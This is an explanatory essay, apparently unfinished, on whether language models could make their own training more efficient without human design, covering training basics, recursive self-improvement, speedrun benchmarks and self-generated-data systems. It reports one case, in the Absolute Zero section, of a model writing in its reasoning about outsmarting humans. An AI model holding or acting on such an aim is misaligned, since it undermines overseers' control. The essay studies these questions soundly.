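# Whether AI systems trained on the internet could improve their own training efficiency without human design

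## What is the suggestion, and what would count as its coming true?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the public internet, adjusting it until it predicts that writing well. Research papers on how to train language models, code for doing so and forum threads about failed attempts are all on the web, so much of this material is probably in the training data. The suggestion is that a model could use what it has learned from this material to make its own training, or that of the model that replaces it, cheaper or faster without people designing the improvement.

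Whether this has happened, or could, depends heavily on the meaning of "its own training", which covers several quite different activities, and "without human design", which is a matter of degree. Clarifying these phrases takes some knowledge of how training works.

### How training works

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine how the program turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, changes that. A training program takes passages from the collection of text (the corpus) and cuts them into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program compares this with the token that actually does.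 The error at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave it 50 per cent has an error of 0.69, and a model that gave it 1 per cent has an error of 4.6. The average over all N positions is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *t* | the tokens before it)

After each batch of text, the training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss. A component called the *optimiser* then sets how far each weight moves. This cycle typically repeats many thousands of times. Developers also measure the loss on text kept out of training. They use this *validation loss* to check whether the model has learned something general or merely memorised its training text.

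The optimiser is ordinary code that runs alongside the model and is not part of it. Training a model on every paper about optimisers makes it better at predicting sentences about them, but doesn't change the optimiser that adjusts its weights. For what the model has learned to affect training, someone or something has to use it to change the training code.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so a model with one billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Developers care about this number because chips and electricity cost money.

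Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is awkward to use for anything else. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the optimiser strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Developers can then add a *harness*, code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. This makes the model an *agent*, which can run programs and work through many steps towards a goal. Agents are relevant to this question because they can edit training code.

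### What it means to train more efficiently

*Training efficiency* is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that reaches the same level with half the operations doubles efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition under the name "algorithmic efficiency" and illustrates it with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency on this measure therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and a job that would have taken a given machine a month now takes about an hour.

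Cunningham and colleagues describe the example as a fall in training *time* but treat the same factor as a gain in efficiency, which they define in terms of compute. Time and compute fall by the same factor only if the hardware performs the same number of operations per second throughout. GPT-2's loss is also easy to reach by now. The other estimates they collect range from 1.5 to 3 times a year for pretraining and from 3.5 to 10 times a year for the whole process, so the answer depends a lot on what one measures.

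These figures don't show who found the savings. For most of those seven years, no AI system could have contributed much to the search, so the credit belongs to human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, signs that AI systems speed up AI research have emerged only over the past year. Rapid progress in training efficiency alone is therefore not evidence for the suggestion.

### Where the idea comes from

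The idea is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good made the founding argument in 1965, in a passage quoted on organism.earth. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

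That conclusion needs a further premise about how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to produce the next one. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (cited in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The thesis is far from obvious. Cunningham and colleagues reply to Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find as research goes on, or if the process runs short of some input that intelligence cannot replace.

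Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the idea more concrete with the "seed AI". In the 2007 text that Cunningham quotes, this is an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. *Seed ai*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, describes a program that begins with minimal intelligence and repeatedly rewrites its own source code "without human intervention" until it matches or exceeds people. Yudkowsky, however, expected true recursive self-improvement only after the system had reached significant general intelligence.

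Yudkowsky's mailing-list post *Re: Seed AI milestones* distinguishes weak self-improvement, which is simply learning, from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an external process improves the system without itself becoming more powerful. Pretraining is weak self-improvement in this sense, because the model gets better while the optimiser stays the same.

The internet enters with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, sets out Bostrom's model as an equation:

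rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be very low for what he called content. A machine of roughly human ability could quickly read the enormous amount of text on the internet and become much more capable. This reserve of unread text is the "content overhang". Such gains could help move a system towards the "crossover", the point beyond which it improves mainly through its own actions rather than other people's work.

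Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* found a gap in this argument. They asked why a machine of human-level ability that could read at great speed would not have read most of the internet already, when it was much less capable and still learning to read. The gain from reading everything also comes only once, and one commenter thought AI projects had probably used it up by the time they reached human level. Another defended the argument by suggesting that the ability to use text might arrive in a sudden jump, so that weaker machines get nothing out of reading, but admitted that the jump would then need explaining.

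Language models have largely borne the objection out. They become capable by processing the internet during pretraining, while they are still weak, so a finished model has no large store of unread text left to learn from. A narrower version of Bostrom's idea survives. A model has absorbed the literature on training, but (as explained above) this did not change the training code. If an overhang remains, it lies in *using* that knowledge, by running experiments that the papers suggest or combining techniques that nobody has yet tried together. Presumably this reserve is finite too, unless the experiments produce findings that were not in the literature.

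### What "its own training" can mean

In the most literal sense, the model alters itself. This is the idea of a seed AI, and it fits language models badly. The code that defines a language model is fairly short, and the model's abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program. There are still ways for a model to change itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe methods that adjust a model's weights during use, depending on the question. They also describe agents that rewrite their own harness, and regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. But a new harness only changes what the agent achieves with its existing weights, not the weights themselves or the program that produced them.

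A model can also write its own training data. For instance, it might produce thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, after which a checker discards the wrong ones and training continues on the rest. The data changes and the improvement ends up in the weights, but the training program can remain exactly as people wrote it. Chen and colleagues point out that the quality of the signal the model generates for itself limits how much it can improve.

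Alternatively, the model could work as a researcher on its successor. An agent proposes a change to the training code, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if it helps, and the developer trains the next model with the result. Having absorbed the literature on training should help most directly here. But the phrase "its own training" is also least accurate here, because the model that finds the improvement has already finished training and does not benefit from it. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of improvement as compounding across systems rather than within one.

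Research effort on these activities is uneven. Of the 1,250 papers, 393 concern improvement during use, 340 concern training on self-generated data or rewards, and only 139 concern automated research. But the survey is a sample, and Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can see only the work that leading AI companies publish. Companies might well keep automated research on training code private.

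### What "without human design" can mean

People are involved somewhere in almost any result in this area, so asking whether a system improved its training "by itself" tends to lead to an argument about what the phrase means. Four narrower questions are more useful.

- **Who chose the goal?** Somebody, or something, has to decide that the cost of training is the thing to improve, and how to measure it.
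- **Who chose the method?** This is the closest of the four to the ordinary meaning of "design".
- **Who judged the outcome?** A change counts as an improvement only by some standard, and a person, a test or another model has to apply it.
- **Who supplied the compute?** Experiments use chips and electricity, and at present somebody pays for them.

Existing classifications cover parts of this list. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "loop closure" for the extent to which a system generates tasks, obtains feedback, and proposes, selects and applies updates without outside intervention. This combines goal, method and judgement in a single quantity, although a system may choose its method freely without having any say in its goal. Chen and colleagues focus on judgement and distinguish three cases: a person reviews every change, people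 audit the results of an automatic check, or the system validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey falls into the second category. They acknowledge that their scheme takes the objective as given, so it does not cover the choice of goal.

Neither classification has a separate category for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists, list both training compute and human labour as inputs from outside the process. If a system improves only while people keep buying it more chips, people are still supplying a good part of the improvement.

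Suppose a company has a small training program that brings a model to a validation loss of 3.3 in 60 minutes on one machine. On Friday evening an engineer gives an agent access to the machine and tells it to reach the same loss sooner. The agent may edit the training code, but not the held-back text or the script that measures the loss. It runs about 50 experiments over the weekend and keeps two changes. One is an optimiser setting from a published paper, which reaches the target in 10 per cent fewer steps. The other is a new *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. The agent found it by trial and error, and it does the same arithmetic faster. With both changes the run takes 48 minutes, a result confirmed with the script in several repeat runs. On Monday the engineer reads the changes and copies them into the code for the company's next model.

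The run is 1.25 times as fast, but training efficiency in the strict sense rose only by a factor of about 1.11, because the kernel saved time without reducing the number of operations. Both gains are useful, but reports of such results do not always distinguish them.

The engineer chose the goal, and the company supplied the compute. The agent chose the method within limits the engineer had set, but human researchers had already designed half of that method and published it in a paper. A script written by people tested the result, and the engineer checked it again before allowing its use in the next model.

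Requiring the system to be the answer to all four questions seems too strict, though by that standard the weekend's work clearly doesn't count. Someone who orders a house and pays for it has not designed it, and choosing a goal and paying for compute look more like ordering than designing. The method matters most. Judgement is harder to place, because a fixed test that people write once leaves the design to the system, while a person who picks the winner from many candidates does part of the designing. On this more generous reading, the weekend's work is a small instance of the suggestion, at least for the kernel. However, the kernel is the part that depends least on anything in the training data about training. To attribute the gain to what the model had read, one would have to compare the agent with another that lacked the same knowledge.

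### How this relates to recursive self-improvement

Writers on the subject usually call it *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree on what the term means. Two contributors to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sort the usage in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. They write that everyone has in mind some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some people, among them the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a fully autonomous system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and in June 2026 they wrote that this had not yet happened. Clark's own usage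 varies, however. Cunningham quotes him from the same month distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound.

Whether a result counts as recursive self-improvement can depend on which of these definitions is used. The weekend experiment counts if any feedback is enough, since one model's output was used to make the next, but it does not count if the term requires full autonomy. If the term requires accelerating feedback, a single result cannot settle the question. We would need a series of results to see whether each model finds the next saving sooner than the last one did.

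The loosest definition is also too broad. Cunningham and colleagues observe that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could be said to contribute to its own improvement. They avoid the term in their models and instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Whether that occurs depends on the strength of the feedback, which one can at least try to measure.

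For the question of training efficiency, the most useful sense is a middle one, in which improvement is recursive when it also makes a system better at producing further improvements. The company's weekend gain does not meet that standard, because faster code makes the next model cheaper to train but no better at finding further improvements, unless the company uses the savings to train a more capable model.

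## What does a model trained on the internet know about its own training?

The agent in the weekend example could shorten training only because an engineer had given it access to the training code. Pretraining doesn't give a model that access, but it does teach the model a good deal about training, which an agent may be able to use once somebody gives it access.

### Why reading about training does not change it

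Other parts of training besides the optimiser also sit outside the model. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect's account of an experiment with two agents, lists settings in the training script that include the starting values of the weights, the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) and the schedule by which that rate changes during the run. The agents could change any of these by editing a file. The order in which the model receives the text is also set outside it, though Prime Intellect kept the data fixed.

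A model in pretraining cannot edit its training script. Even if its weights encoded a better learning rate than the one in use, no mechanism would copy that value into the script.

The loss doesn't reward the model for improving its own training either. If the corpus contains the sentence "halving the learning rate made training twice as fast", pretraining rewards the model for predicting those words, whether or not they are true and whatever the learning rate of the current run. The loss also doesn't measure how many steps training took, so a model that reaches a loss of 3.28 after 3,000 steps scores the same as one that needed 6,000.

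### In-context learning

Language models can still learn in a way that developers did not program. If a prompt contains a few words of an invented language with their translations, a model can often translate a new word built from the same parts. This is called *in-context learning*. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write that the model produces the right output from examples in the prompt "without adapting its parameters", meaning its weights.

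Researchers understand this best for simple numerical problems. Suppose that each example in the prompt pairs an input *x* with an output *y*, that the hidden rule is *y = wx*, and that the model must predict the output for a new input. The usual way to find *w* is gradient descent, the method on which most optimisers build. One starts with a guess, measures the error on the examples, and moves the guess in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences and the first guess is *w* = 0, one step with learning rate η gives:

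w = η × Σ xᵢyᵢ

The prediction for a new input *x* is then:

prediction = η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

With the examples 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, the sum of xᵢyᵢ is 28. A learning rate of 1/14 gives *w* = 2, so the prediction for an input of 4 is 8, which is correct.

The second formula is a weighted sum of the answers in the prompt, where each weight depends on how an example's input relates to the new one. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain *attention* layers that compute similar sums, although ordinary attention also passes the weights through a further function. In principle, one layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can carry out several. The value *w* exists only as an intermediate result, and the network's own weights stay the same.

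Garg and colleagues (2022), Akyürek and colleagues (2022) and von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on random linear regression problems. Ahn and colleagues take the results as evidence that the networks learn to implement gradient descent. If so, training can produce a learning procedure that nobody programmed into the network.

It is much less clear that ordinary language models work this way. Dai and colleagues (2023) claimed in the title of their paper that language models "implicitly perform gradient descent". Other researchers soon re-examined that claim in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). A reason for caution is that training only on regression problems strongly favours a procedure that solves them, whereas web text contains many kinds of task. Ahn and colleagues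 also acknowledge that it is hard even to define mathematically what learning gradient descent for general functions would mean.

In-context learning doesn't make training more efficient. It helps with the task in the prompt, but its intermediate results disappear when the prompt ends, and the next conversation starts from the same weights. Agents can get around this to some extent by keeping notes. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a log file let a new agent take over when the previous one ran out of room in its prompt. But the new agent had to read the log, and its weights would retain nothing from it unless somebody later used the log as training data.

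### What the web supplies and what it leaves out

Parts of the public record on training are very detailed. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Every record includes the code changes and a description, often with links to the papers or posts behind the idea.

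The speedrun also suggests that competent use of techniques that were already public would have produced a large part of its 31-fold speed-up. METR sorted the records by the source of their main idea and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Substantial adaptations of existing work contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the full speed-up.

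But this was mostly catching up with the literature. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (an optimiser called Muon), compared with a third of the later ones. Knowledge of the literature helps most when a training program lags behind it, and the programs of leading AI companies presumably lag much less than the speedrun's did in 2024.

The record also has large gaps. It contains the ideas that worked but, as METR points out, not the failed attempts of people and agents. A model trained on it may learn that a technique helped without learning how many similar ones failed to. The record also has little on very large training runs, because few organisations can afford them and those companies keep many of their results private. A technique that works in a model with 124 million weights may not work in one with 100 billion. Muon did transfer to large models, including Kimi K2 and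 GLM-4.5, but METR expects that many small-scale tricks will not.

Developers collect most of the corpus before pretraining starts, so a base model cannot have read an account of its own pretraining. Its apparent knowledge of its own training is knowledge about earlier models.

The shortage of negative results may ease. Prime Intellect published the logs of about 10,000 runs by its agents, along with the agents' working notes, and most of those runs were presumably failures. If developers include such logs in future training data, later models will be trained on far more examples of what does not work.

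### Can agents use what they have read?

To have read about a technique is one thing, and to make it work in code is another. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested the second ability with 19 tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun. In each task, the agent receives the training script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It may get a hint about the winning change, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in prose or a short paper. It may also get a combination of these, or nothing. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

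share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − time of next record)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets to 9.5, it has recovered 25 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues ran four models with five search procedures and six hint conditions, repeating each combination three times, for 6,840 runs in total. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent of the speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, recovering about 40 per cent with pseudocode and 46 per cent with all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third.

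The agents often failed even when given a description of the answer, so missing knowledge cannot have been the only obstacle. In a smaller experiment, putting knowledge the models may have lacked into the prompt did not help either. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software module released in August 2024, possibly after the models' training data ended. Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of it, with examples, to the prompt, but the share recovered fell from 10 to 6 per cent for o3-mini and from 9 to 7 per cent for R1.

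Those models are now old. In August 2026, Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a harder test with 153 runs by agents based on 18 newer models. The agents had no hints or internet access, but could work for days on eight H200 chips. They tried to reduce the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, starting from 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by humans was 2,600. An improvement counted only if eight training runs on fixed random seeds had an average loss below 3.27859, which made a lucky pass very unlikely.

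The best run, by an agent based on Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human entry. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose agents worked for about ten hours on average and faced one record at a time. Each figure is also a model's best run, usually out of at least three. And fewer steps do not always mean less compute, since an elaborate optimiser can need more operations per step. Even so, the results are a big advance on those of earlier agents, which struggled to implement changes that people had described to them. Agents did much worse in a related test by the company Intology, where they recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days, according to Prime Intellect.

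Prime Intellect found that almost all the models arrived at the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or blamed the idea for their own bugs. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had been trained on much the same literature, which gave them all the same ideas but not the same skill at testing them.

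### When the answers are in the training data

A model can also do well on such a test by reproducing answers from its training data. Two equally skilled models could score differently if one was trained on text up to early 2024 and the other on text up to 2026. The second model's training data probably includes the winning code for dozens of speedrun records, so it will reproduce those records more easily, even though it is no better at finding the next one. This problem is called *contamination*, and it tends to make newer models look better on older tests.

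Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen some of the solutions, though the low scores suggest that this helped little at the time. Such exposure could matter more in Prime Intellect's later test. The best public human result had reached 2,990 steps by mid-May 2026, so a model with training data up to that date could have read how to close around 40 per cent of the gap. Prime Intellect says only that the models' data ended at different dates.

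One precaution is to start agents from the latest record, so that they have no published solution to copy. METR notes that this removes only direct contamination. An idea that beats the record may still be in a paper on another subject, which is much harder to rule out.

If the score is meant to measure whether models can use what they have read, recalling a published technique and applying it correctly is a success. The score is misleading when used to predict progress at the frontier, because nobody has yet published the techniques that further progress would need.

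### Remembering and looking things up

Agents with internet access can look up existing methods, but many seem to rely on memory anyway. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on six machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and forecasting time series. Each agent did every task once with a collection of relevant papers and code and once without. Five of the agents could search the web freely, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 runs. When agents had the collection, they opened just 5.4 per cent of it. The collection improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15. None of the tasks involved training a language model from scratch, so the pattern may differ there.

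Prime Intellect's May experiment suggests that looking things up matters more when a field is moving quickly. Its two agents could read other people's entries to the speedrun, and both beat the human record of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 with 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 with 2,950. But they needed new human records to keep improving. The Claude agent found one important component, Contra-Muon, only because a restart led it to check the latest entries again. Such gains still depend on people who design and publish new methods, which weakens the case for calling them improvements without human design.

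Internet access may also hinder agents. In a few trials before its August test, Prime Intellect found that agents were slightly more creative without it. The company suspects that its earlier agents had focused too much on existing entries.

### Recombining and inventing

Yang and colleagues measured the originality of agents' methods by comparing them with 327 human entries for the same six tasks. They broke the human entries into modules, each covering one step of a method, and recorded which options people had chosen for each module. They then counted the modules in which an agent's method differed from the nearest human one. In 45.3 per cent of cases no module differed, and in another 28.4 per cent exactly one did. The framework built from the human entries could accommodate 96.8 per cent of the agents' methods.

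That last figure is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. If an agent made a new choice within an existing module, Yang and colleagues added it to the framework, so a method could contain something new and still count as fitting. The human methods fit by construction, so the figure doesn't show how often a new human method would fall outside the framework. A more informative figure is the 95.3 per cent of the agents' individual choices that people had already made. Recombining existing choices can still work, but not reliably. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 set-ups, and in all ten the best method combined the predictions of several models.

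Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found even less novelty. They ran seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks and took each model's best solution to each task. Language models judged only 3 of the 252 solutions to be new approaches, though they may misjudge what is new.

The speedrun's official history is less conclusive. It credits four records to AI agents working with people, and METR classes the ideas behind all four as imported or adapted. But if a third of recent records are inventions, four records chosen at random would include none about 20 per cent of the time. METR also says these records look similar to recent human ones. One of the agents found that the compiled program was ignoring one of its own settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

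*Progress over Points* (2025) describes another success, in which a system based on OpenAI's o3 sped up the leading speedrun code of August 2025 by lowering the numerical precision of some of the optimiser's calculations. The gain was about as large as those of the preceding human records. Lowering precision is a standard way to save time, but applying it here was still useful.

Prime Intellect tested invention more directly in one phase of its May experiment by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. In August, with stronger models, no run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect is unsure whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the speedrun, where small refinements bring quick gains.

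### Can imitation lead beyond human methods?

A model that learns by predicting what people write isn't necessarily unable to find better training methods than they have. Results like these may seem to support the familiar argument that it is, since it can at best write what people would have written. The argument is partly right, because pretraining rewards a match with the text, mistakes included, but that doesn't establish that the model can't find better methods.

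The text a model is trained on comes from many people. No researcher has read every paper on training, and a model could combine findings from two groups that had never heard of each other. The result might be something neither group could have produced alone, even though every part of it came from people.

Predicting people can also require knowing more than they do. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars for years without discovering the laws behind them. An AI that had to predict his next entry would do better if it worked out those laws, so training would favour whatever in the network did so. This argument is about what is possible in principle. The page acknowledges that current models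 do not yet seem quite able to do this, and cites studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

The most important reply is that systems can learn from results as well as from examples. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without any human games. It played itself millions of times and then defeated earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players. AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, found more efficient sorting algorithms. An agent that edits training code can learn in the same way, because a test run shows whether a change helped, even if nobody has written about that change.

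However, getting this feedback takes far more compute than in Go. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours for 10,000 runs, or about 1.4 chip-hours each, on a model that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, a million experiments would take 1.4 million chip-hours. The results are also harder to interpret. A game of Go has a clear winner, while a slightly lower loss may be noise, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

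## Can a model improve itself by writing its own training data or editing its own weights?

An agent that speeds up a training script helps the next model but leaves its own weights unchanged. A model can help change its own weights in two ways. It can write text that developers then train it on, or it can calculate new values for some of its weights and write them in directly. The first method is several years old, while the main results on the second date from November 2026.

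Good human text is running short, which gives developers a practical reason to want models to write their own training data. But a model will include its own mistakes in the data it writes, so whether it learns anything useful depends on how that data is processed before training.

### Generate, filter, train

In the basic loop, the model attempts a set of problems, often several times each, and then trains on the attempts that a *verifier* accepts. The verifier might be an answer key, a proof checker, another model or a person.

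Suppose that a model gets 40 per cent of problems right, and that the verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are right and 36 of those pass. The other 60 are wrong and 12 of those pass. The training data therefore contains 48 answers, of which 36, or 75 per cent, are right. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*:

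share right after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of *a* to *b*. Here the ratio is 4.5, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into odds of 3 to 1. An uninformative verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the share of right answers stays at 40 per cent. Making such a verifier stricter only reduces the amount of data.

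The filtered data is 75 per cent right, but a model trained on it won't necessarily be right as often. Suppose that half of the problems are easy and the model solves 80 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and it solves none. The model still solves 40 per cent overall, and the filtered data is still 75 per cent right. But all 36 right answers in that data are to easy problems, and all ten answers to hard problems are wrong. Training on this data might improve the model on easy problems, most of which it could already solve, and teach it mistakes on the hard ones.

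The loop itself also uses compute, because the model has to write 100 answers to get 48 training examples. A higher score is therefore evidence of more efficient training only if the comparison with other methods includes that compute.

### STaR

*STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, was an early and influential version of the loop. It trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, to reason step by step, starting from a few worked examples. GPT-J generated reasoning and an answer for each question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. If the answer was correct, the researchers added the reasoning to the training data. If it was wrong, they gave GPT-J the right answer, had it generate reasoning that led there, and trained on the result with the hint removed. To avoid overfitting, they restarted from the original GPT-J in each round and trained it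 on the newest data.

GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the researchers trained it to answer without reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large, scored 73 per cent when it was also trained to answer without reasoning. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining GPT-3 took roughly 20 times as much compute as pretraining GPT-J, so on this one test STaR looks like a large reduction in compute. But STaR did not make GPT-J equal to GPT-3 at anything else, and a model that writes out its reasoning uses more compute on every answer, so it seems fairer to describe the result as a higher test score.

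A weakness of the design is that its verifier, the answer key, checks only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so worthless reasoning that ends in a random guess passes 20 per cent of the time, the same false-acceptance rate as in the example above. On yes-or-no questions it would pass half the time. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on simple arithmetic.

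People supplied almost everything except the reasoning: the questions, the answer key, the first examples and the procedure.

### Systems that set their own problems

Two systems from 2025 removed the supply of questions and answers, and they replaced the answer key in very different ways.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues made two copies of one base model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. Nobody knows the right answer, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as right. If *s* is the share of attempts that agree with that answer, the Challenger's main reward is:

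reward = 1 − 2 × |s − ½|

The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers to a problem match its most common answer, and zero when all of them do. This pushes the Challenger towards problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on problems of medium difficulty, with its most common answer to each treated as correct.

A model can improve by taking a vote among its own answers and training on the winner, as long as its errors are scattered rather than systematic. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time on some problem and its wrong answers are spread evenly over six different mistakes, each mistake gets 10 per cent of the votes and the right answer wins. Training on that answer then makes the model right more often. But if 45 per cent of its attempts make the same mistake, the mistake wins, and training strengthens it.

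Both effects seem to have been at work. Over three rounds, the average score of a model with four billion weights rose by about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks, while the share of majority answers that a stronger model judged correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Because the problems were getting harder, the Solver's votes, which the loop used to verify answers, became less reliable.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids this by checking answers with a Python interpreter, which runs the programs, rather than by majority vote. The model writes a small program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. For instance, a program that doubles the numbers in a list and reverses their order turns [1, 2, 3] into [6, 4, 2]. The model then has to work out the output, a suitable input or the program from the other two. As in *R-Zero*, it gets a higher reward for setting problems that it can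 solve only sometimes. A coding model with seven billion weights gained about ten points on average across coding and mathematics tests, although it had trained only on coding problems it had set for itself. Worryingly, a model from another family wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting humans, and the researchers concluded that such systems still need supervision.

Both systems saved human labour rather than compute, because nobody had to write problems or mark answers. People still designed the rewards and chose subjects where answers are easy to compare or check. Both systems started from models already trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code, so "zero" refers only to the last stage of training.

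### SEAL

People chose the training settings in all of these systems. SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), comes closer than any of them to a model that designs its own training, because it lets the model choose some of the settings. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write "self-edits", which contain training examples and, in some tasks, instructions for training on them. The model can select the data, the learning rate and the number of training iterations, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

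The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes a training method with two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as restatements and inferences. A training program uses these notes to adjust a small set of added weights, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes several sets of notes, and the system keeps those that led to better answers. The model trains on these and so learns to write notes that are useful for its own training.

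The passages came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The seven-billion-weight model answered about 33 per cent of the questions correctly before training, and training on the passages themselves barely changed that. With SEAL it reached 47 per cent, slightly more than with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a second test the model chose training settings for visual puzzles, and El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports a success rate of 72.5 per cent. Without the outer loop, the rate was 20 per cent. However, the researchers had selected a few puzzles that were solvable with good settings, and the model chose from options they had written.

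SEAL's main failure is forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, each update damaged what it had learned from earlier ones. According to El Español, the researchers warn that self-modification can overwrite valuable information unless something protects it. This would be a serious problem for a system meant to keep improving over a long time.

SEAL got more out of each passage, which could be called data efficiency, but it didn't save compute. To judge each candidate set of notes, the system has to train a copy of the model and test it, which took about 30 to 45 seconds even at this small scale. People supplied the passages, the questions that served as the verifier, and both loops.

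### Model collapse

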